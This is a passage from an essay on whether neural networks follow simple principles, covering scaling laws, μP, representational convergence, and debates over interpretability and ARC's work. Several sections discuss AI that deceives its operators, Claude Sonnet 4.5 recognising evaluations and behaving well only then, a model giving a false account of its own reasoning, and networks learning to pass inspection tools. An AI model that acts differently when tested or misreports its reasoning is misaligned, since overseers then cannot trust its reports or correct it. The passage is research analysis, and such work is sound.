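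Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to living organisms, which are intricate even though the principles of evolution are simple. Their comparison is close to the simple-learner view, except that the features for Texas and the paths for addition show that people can understand some of a trained model's contents.

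## Whether the training of neural networks follows simple laws

Even if trained networks are as intricate as living organisms, their training might follow simple laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. (This is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon.) They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", because it would explain how training changes a network's weights, much as classical mechanics explains how forces move objects. It would mostly predict averages and totals, such as a network's overall error, rather than individual weights.

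In their view, the main difficulty is "not opacity, but complexity". The basic rule for each step of training is short:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the loss L measures the network's errors. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every weight at every step, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a simple description of the data. Physicists had the same difficulty with protein folding. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a few quantities could summarise a brain as temperature and pressure summarise a gas, but Simon and colleagues expect that such quantities exist for training.

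They offer five lines of evidence. First, mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, for example, only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Second, networks become easier to analyse when theorists assume they have infinitely many neurons, as physicists do with the particles in a gas. Third, some measurements of real networks follow simple formulas. Fourth, theory can predict how settings such as the learning rate should change with a network's size. Fifth, networks with different designs often behave alike, which suggests a common cause.

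One simple formula concerns how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the loss in some direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. Each training step then multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and λ is 150, x is multiplied by −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If λ is 250, the factor is −1.5 and each step ends further away. The steps diverge when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here. When researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the greatest curvature climbs to about 2/η and stays there. It stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists cannot yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

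### Predicting the loss of a larger model

The best-known regularities are neural scaling laws, which predict how a network's loss falls as it grows and trains on more data. A common formula for language models is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. E is a floor that no amount of size or data can remove.

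Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 language models in 2022. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from a published figure in 2024 and got a better fit, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The values depend on the data and the design, and companies rarely publish them for their newest models. The refitted formula gives these predictions.

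| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computation | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 14% |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes about 56 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. The original fit also predicts a loss of 2.13 for the middle model, but it puts the floor at 1.69 instead of 1.82. The formula is therefore more reliable for models near the tested range than for the limit of what scaling can achieve.

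Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents α and β from the data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues think such a regular pattern must have a simple explanation. It may, but the network's contents could still be complicated. Eric Michaud, one of the co-authors, proposed with other colleagues in 2023 that networks learn many separate skills, starting with the ones they need most often. Suppose the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A network that has learned the first 10 skills then has about ten times as much loss left to remove as one that has learned the first 100. The loss follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill separately. This account is compatible with the many-mechanisms view, so a regular scaling law is weak evidence against that view.

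### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Finding a good learning rate by trial and error means training a model many times, which is too expensive for the largest models. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, lets engineers find a good rate on a small model and use it to set the rate for a large one.

A neuron in a hidden layer adds up signals from n neurons in the layer before, where n is the network's width. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the total grows only in proportion to √n. Designers usually compensate by making the starting weights about 1/√n in size. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce one another and their combined effect grows in proportion to n.

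With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, each step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If a neuron receives n signals of about 1 in size, one step can change their weighted sum by up to about nη. Suppose the best rate for a network of width 256 is 0.004, so that the sum can change by about 1 at each step. At width 4,096, the same rate could change it by about 16, enough to make training unstable. The wider network needs a rate 16 times smaller, or 0.00025, to keep the change at about 1.

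The input layer can keep the same learning rate as the network widens, because each of its neurons still has the same number of inputs. μP also shrinks the network's output more than older methods do. This lets the internal features of a very wide network continue to develop, whereas otherwise the network can reduce its loss while its features hardly change. The mathematics behind μP shows that, in the limit of infinite width, every workable way of scaling these settings leads to one of these two outcomes.

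Greg Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by training transformers of different widths. Under the usual method, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under μP, the best base rate, before the adjustment for width, stayed nearly constant. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once, and the resulting model outperformed the published version.

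μP is the clearest case of theory usefully guiding training, although the theory is incomplete. It describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. μP also sets the size of the training steps but does not predict what the network will learn.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If networks with different designs and data developed the same internal representations, a theory of one might apply to all. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are converging in this way. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar model of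 the world that produced both.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared pairs of networks by giving both the same items and listing each item's nearest neighbours inside each network. The similarity score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. The paper also compared vision models looking at Wikipedia pictures with language models reading the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, even when the vision models had never trained on text.

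Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve a large number of tasks, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution. But the agreement between vision models and language models was modest, with the highest scores around 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining difference was mostly noise. Some differences must remain, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

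Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity give large models inflated scores. Wider networks can look alike by chance when a measure compares the overall geometry of their representations. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives more chances of a high score, and researchers usually report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

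To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the comparison many times. They took as a threshold the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, subtracted it from the real score, and rescaled the result so that complete agreement still scored 1. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

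They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are growing more alike in which items they place close together, but not in exact distances or overall geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds the link between similarity and performance only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

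*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed two questions, whether the structure is local or global and whether exact distances count. The researchers linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted how many links two networks shared. This measure also rose with ability after correction. But agreement fell sharply when they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's credit to about 39 per cent, only about 35 per cent of the original agreement remained.

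This is good evidence that networks agree more about relationships than about distances, but the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest set of connections always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. The correlation of 0.968 between its results and those of the nearest-neighbour measure is therefore not surprising.

Even if networks converged fully, what they learn could still be complicated. Two accurate street maps of London agree because they describe the same city, however complicated its streets are. Convergence would fit well with the view that the learner is simple, because the details would come from the world and not from the learner.

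### One recipe for many tasks

General-purpose models also test how much developers have to build into a model for each subject. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's language models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Protein design reverses the usual folding problem, because the designer starts with a job for the protein and looks for a shape and a sequence that will do it.

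In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then proposed sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which ones to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 proteins tested bound to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another.

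GPT-6.2 could also propose sequences itself. When the researchers gave it three new shapes, 14 of the 107 resulting proteins bound. For one shape, it proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model was not simply recalling a known protein. In a computational test of building proteins around a required fragment, an internal model succeeded in 43.7 per cent of cases and the specialised program RFdiffusion in 27.8 per cent.

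Predicting a complete structure from a sequence remained a clear weakness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. How much the models understand is also disputed. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect certain results reproduce training data. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that frontier models succeed at folding because of memory. But UA.News also reports that Anthropic's Claude models predicted sequences better than specialised protein models did in a test on little-known bacterial proteins.

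These results are evidence against the idea that each subject needs its own hand-built system. The same model that writes essays can do a large part of a protein designer's work, and researchers can change the task by changing the prompt. The results are weaker evidence against specialisation in general, because the specialised programs supplied sequences in the main experiment and are still far better at predicting structures. The results also don't show that GPT-6 uses few mechanisms, since it may have learned many from its training data.

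### Objections to learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues respond to several reasons for doubting that such a theory is possible or worthwhile. One is that researchers have looked for decades without finding one. They reply that the networks that most need explaining are recent and easy to experiment on. This is a good reason to keep looking, but not evidence that a theory exists.

A stronger objection is that the mathematics covers networks much simpler than today's language models. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of individual parts can be useful before anyone can explain a whole model, and they give scaling laws and μP as examples. *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds these applications weak, arguing that the theory has mostly explained facts researchers already knew and that μP could have come from experiments or toy models. Engineers had also told the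 reviewer that academic theories of this kind were not useful for large language models in practice.

The reviewer is largely right about theory but less so about laws. Scaling laws help companies decide how large a model to train and how much data to use, but researchers found them by measurement and still cannot derive their exponents. μP came from theory, and the chip company Cerebras used it in 2023 to train some of its openly released language models, so the engineers' experience is not universal. Learning mechanics aims for simple explanations, so it is hardly a criticism that a simple model can reproduce part of the theory.

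The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics would not reveal which algorithms a particular network has learned. The formula in the table can predict a loss of 2.13, but not that a model will add pencils correctly and chickens incorrectly. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to help interpretability researchers by explaining how features and circuits form. This division of labour is reasonable, but in proposing it they accept the objection, because they leave interpretability researchers to work out which algorithms a network has learned.

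Another objection is that AI systems will understand deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved and think that overseeing AI will require a theory people can understand. The reviewer considers this their weakest reply. It depends on how long human experts can still contribute, though that only affects who will find the theory and has no bearing on whether a simple one exists.

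The remaining dispute is whether researchers need a theory of learning or a theory of data. One commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theories of learning have had so little to do with frontier models that most of the complexity must be in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want both theories, and the no-free-lunch theorem and the shuffled-label experiment support that position. If most of the complexity comes from the data, short laws of training would fit the view that the learner is simple.

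## What each position implies for understanding AI systems

Whether people should try to find out what a network has learned, and how, depends a good deal on how complex they expect minds to be. AI safety researchers have argued about this for about a decade, and each of the four positions would justify different research.

### Studying ideal agents first

Someone who holds the few-principles view has reason to look for the principles before building the machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked this way in the 2010s, and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), disagreed with its approach. Both thought that a very capable system could pursue worthless goals and would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators. Both also thought that fixing one failure at a time would leave the underlying problem in place. They disagreed about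 whether anyone could make a messy system safe, such as one produced by gradient descent.

MIRI's researchers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought that things that look messy often have simple principles nobody has found yet. They looked for these principles by asking which mental procedure would produce a given puzzle or habit of thought. Search in chess, for example, idealises how players think ahead. Such a procedure explains the actions of a machine that approximates it, because the machine acts for the same reasons an idealised person would. A neural network that learns to guess whether mathematical statements are true has no such explanation. Its guesses may be good, but they don't show anyone how to reason about statements that are still unproved.

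In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares predicts that anyone who saw in detail how language models work would find "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks, as people often do when they look closely at old software or a bureaucracy. He still wants a theory, because tests on a weaker system may not show how it will behave once it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would be a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of one town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Only a theory of how Bob thinks could connect the trial to the real case, and it would have to be right the first time. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed nearly every test for two centuries, but it would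 misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

Soares is arguing that people need a theory of cognition, not that a simple one exists. He also expects that untangling the mess would make AI more capable before it made AI safe. So by 2023 he was recommending that people stop and look for another route to a good future, with a real science of AI as the fallback.

### Working with systems that nobody fully understands

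Christiano thought the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and that training would usually find them more effectively than people could write them down. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so he thought they were unlikely to invent a cleaner kind of AI that could compete with the rest. He looked instead for a way to turn whatever technique worked best into an equally capable system that did what people wanted. If this was impossible, he expected to find a definite reason, which would help persuade others that they had to coordinate.

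Statistics gives one such reason. Statisticians can put an upper limit on a model's likely errors on new cases if those cases come from the same source as the training data. This guarantee fails if a program can reliably tell the new cases from the training data, because two models can then agree on all the training data and behave completely differently on the new cases.

Much of Christiano's plan depended on oversight. A person can spend a whole day examining a decision that took an AI one second, as long as they examine few enough decisions. If they check one in 100,000, spending eight hours on each check averages about 0.3 seconds per decision. They can also get help from AI systems that have already passed such checks. The plan suits the many-mechanisms view because it doesn't require anyone to know how the system works inside, but it does require that people can recognise bad behaviour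 when someone points it out. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. Dai thought that some possible designs are almost certainly both safe and efficient, so nobody was likely to prove such systems impossible. But Dai expected that, for many unrelated reasons, they would cost more to design, maintain and secure than systems with simpler goals. On this view, making AI safe is itself a problem with no clean theory.

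### Could training produce simpler systems?

If a short procedure produces the complexity, as the simple-learner view holds, people may also be able to change that procedure. Daniel Filan hoped to do this to get systems that are mechanistically transparent, meaning that people understand their internal structure well enough to know how they behave on any input. A short sorting program is transparent in this sense, whereas the work a student shows in an exam explains only one answer.

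Dai's prediction that a trained network would look like spaghetti code was an objection to this hope, but it was about networks trained only to be capable. Filan thought training could plausibly be steered towards simpler networks, partly because he had ideas about how to do it and partly because few people had tried. A critic suggested that few had tried because understanding networks doesn't help much with practical work. Filan replied that most researchers had not considered it, and that those who had done something similar had learned useful things. They found, for example, that adding a picture of a baseball to a whale's fin made one network mistake the whale for a great white shark.

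The critic also doubted that transparency was the most useful kind of explanation, and compared a human chess player with a simple chess program. When asked why she moved her queen forward, the human says she sees no checkmate yet but wants to attack, and plans to bring up her bishop next. The program reports that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. The human's answer seems much more helpful to anyone looking for mistakes.

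Filan agreed that it was better for finding mistakes in chess. But he thought the program's answer was better for finding mistakes in how the player thinks, such as not looking far enough ahead. The program's answer also applies to every position and is less likely to be made up. This last advantage matters for language models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers was false.

The critic and Filan also had different dangers in mind. The critic worried mainly about an unusual input that would cause a system to deceive people, and explaining that one case might be enough to catch it. Filan wanted reasons to trust a system before anyone deployed it, including in situations nobody could simulate.

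Leo Gao has since shown with sparse models at OpenAI that training can produce more readable networks, though it takes a great deal of computation. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has a less demanding plan. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of training a model on text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into labeled features so that developers can keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate features from the update fails because the network learns the habit another way, but the company says that other algorithms work.

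This approach uses a partial understanding of the network to choose what it learns, without making the network simpler as Filan's approach does. Goodfire argues that broad traits, such as how cautious or wordy a model is, are already fairly easy to shape. Developers risk losing an independent check, however. If they train a network with the same tools they later use to inspect it, a good result may show only that the network has learned to pass the tools' checks. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, which would help unless both sets missed the same things.

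### The dispute over reverse-engineering

The separable-parts view implies that we should study networks by taking them apart, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that this is mostly a mistake. It compares AI models to the weather and to human minds, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over another.

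People who doubt that a short explanation can capture an AI model point mainly to the difference in length. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

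The argument from complexity is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but much weaker against explanations of its parts. For example, researchers can explain how InceptionV1 detects curves without summarising the whole network. The claim about efficiency also has exceptions, such as the network that added modulo 113, which was far larger than its description.

The article, published by AI Frontiers, also lists methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the model with random values, so they could not have shown much of what the model had learned. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, but these worked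 less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. This avoids tracing circuits but still assumes that such properties are separable from the rest of what the model does. It is therefore a version of the separable-parts view in which the parts are larger.

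*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Complete access to a network is an advantage, but it doesn't reduce the number of interactions, which is what worries the sceptics.

Some of the strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from researchers who tried to reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and models had begun to use tools and long chains of reasoning, which added complexity. When researchers disable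 one component of a network, others may take over its job, making the component look less important than it was.

The Google DeepMind team now judges its methods by whether they solve practical problems. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a standard set of tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without having to understand the rest of the model, and it worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

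Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to changing a program's settings until it works again. The programmer does not know why the fix worked, so they cannot tell when it will stop working. Future systems may differ greatly from present ones, and a method that people understand is more likely to carry over to them, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

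Gao points to real progress. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, which he thinks leaves plenty of room to measure progress. He hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from 2018, as a step towards larger ones, but accepts that fully understanding networks might be impossible.

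A commenter on Gao's post argued that a person could never fully understand a capable model, because the world is very detailed and the model contains much of that detail. Looking up only the relevant part would not solve the problem, because being certain of an answer about one behaviour would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. This objection applies to certainty, but many uses of interpretability require much less.

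### How much understanding each purpose requires

Predicting a model's average behaviour requires very little understanding of how it works. If a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true error rate on prompts of that kind is very probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure. The calculation is the same for a network of any size, so irreducible complexity is hardly an obstacle as long as future prompts resemble the test prompts.

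Detecting one dangerous property requires far less than full understanding of a model. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as deception, from a network's internal activity. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. A probe can work even in a very complicated model if the property produces a recognisable pattern in that activity. But researchers have to train and test it on examples they already have. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly say they should lie, and then miss strategic deception.

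Guaranteeing behaviour on unseen inputs is much harder. If testers try a million random prompts and see no catastrophe, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in a million. At a billion similar prompts a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 catastrophes daily. The figure may not apply if an adversary chooses the prompts or the model can distinguish tests from real use.

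Knowing a network's structure can help estimate the probability of rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

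The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause triggers all of them, the probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times greater. Someone therefore has to rule out every connection between them in the network, even those that are almost never active, like the one between the smoke detector and the sprinklers. Irreducible complexity is thus a much greater obstacle to guarantees than to the other two purposes. An average can ignore most of a network's details, and a probe needs only those that reveal one property. A guarantee has to account for every detail that could produce an exception, and in an irreducibly complex network there may be no short way to do that.

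Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is therefore a good reason not to expect guarantees from readable explanations, though their own top-down methods do not provide guarantees either. Partial explanations can still help detect particular problems, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows.

### Explanations written for machines

Long explanations are a problem mainly because people have to read them, and ARC is trying to remove that requirement. It expects an explanation of a network to be perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate, for example, how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe.

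ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. If someone estimates a network's average output from N random inputs, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that an algorithm can use to make an estimate at least as accurate, in about the time it takes to run the network N times. The conjecture also limits the explanation's length to a fixed multiple of the network's. The algorithm has to answer many related questions, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

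The algorithm also has to work from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Suppose a network takes strings of 20 bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Someone relying on samples would estimate an average of 1. ARC's algorithm would count only the 100 inputs it had checked, out of about a million, and estimate about 0.0001. It would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1 before it could raise its estimate to 1. This caution is sensible for a system that may behave well because someone is checking, though it seems absurd for an ordinary program.

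Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and his position has changed less than it may seem. He had expected the details of reasoning to be messy, and he still does not expect explanations of networks to be short. He thinks trained networks are only "quantitatively more complex" than other computations. He therefore considers it very likely that every regularity in their behaviour has an explanation, as surprising patterns in mathematics and physics nearly always do. He gives less than even odds to a second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

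The results so far show why he is cautious. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes tiny networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the largest of these, the researchers worked out what several neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number seen so far. They used the same idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons had too many connections to analyse this way, and the researchers could not calculate the network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as they could measure it by sampling. They would regard such a calculation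 as a major breakthrough. ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. According to the announcement of a contest it runs with AIcrowd, its methods beat sampling on very wide random networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

In the worst case, reading a finished network may never be enough to understand it. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that people learn no more from reading its code than from running it on inputs they choose. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore proposes watching a network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Nobody knows whether training ever scrambles a network this badly. ARC also does not fully understand how to turn such structure into better estimates in any non-trivial case, and it has done little recent work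 on how to define the behaviour it wants.

AI systems may take over much of this work. Google DeepMind says AI agents already carry out some of its investigations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had developed methods for reducing ten known alignment failures. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the automated researchers' results. Researchers could already measure these failures, so the results are relevant to detecting and correcting particular problems, but much less relevant to guarantees about unknown ones.

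An AI interpreter could study a network and tell people in ordinary language what it found. That would make a long explanation easier to use, but people would have to trust the interpreter. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that a model that puts another network's activity into words may invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence.

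Alternatively, the AI could produce an explanation that a separate program checks. People would then have to understand the checker and the claim it checks, but not the explanation, much as mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof that is too long to read. This would make irreducible complexity much less of an obstacle, because a machine can work through a billion steps without needing a summary. It would not help if the explanation were too hard to find, or if nobody could say exactly what counts as a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach produces estimates, which could be wrong, rather than proofs, so people would also need good reasons to trust the estimation method. ARC seems to want that method to remain understandable. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour contest entries that improve people's understanding over "opaque LLM-optimized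 code".
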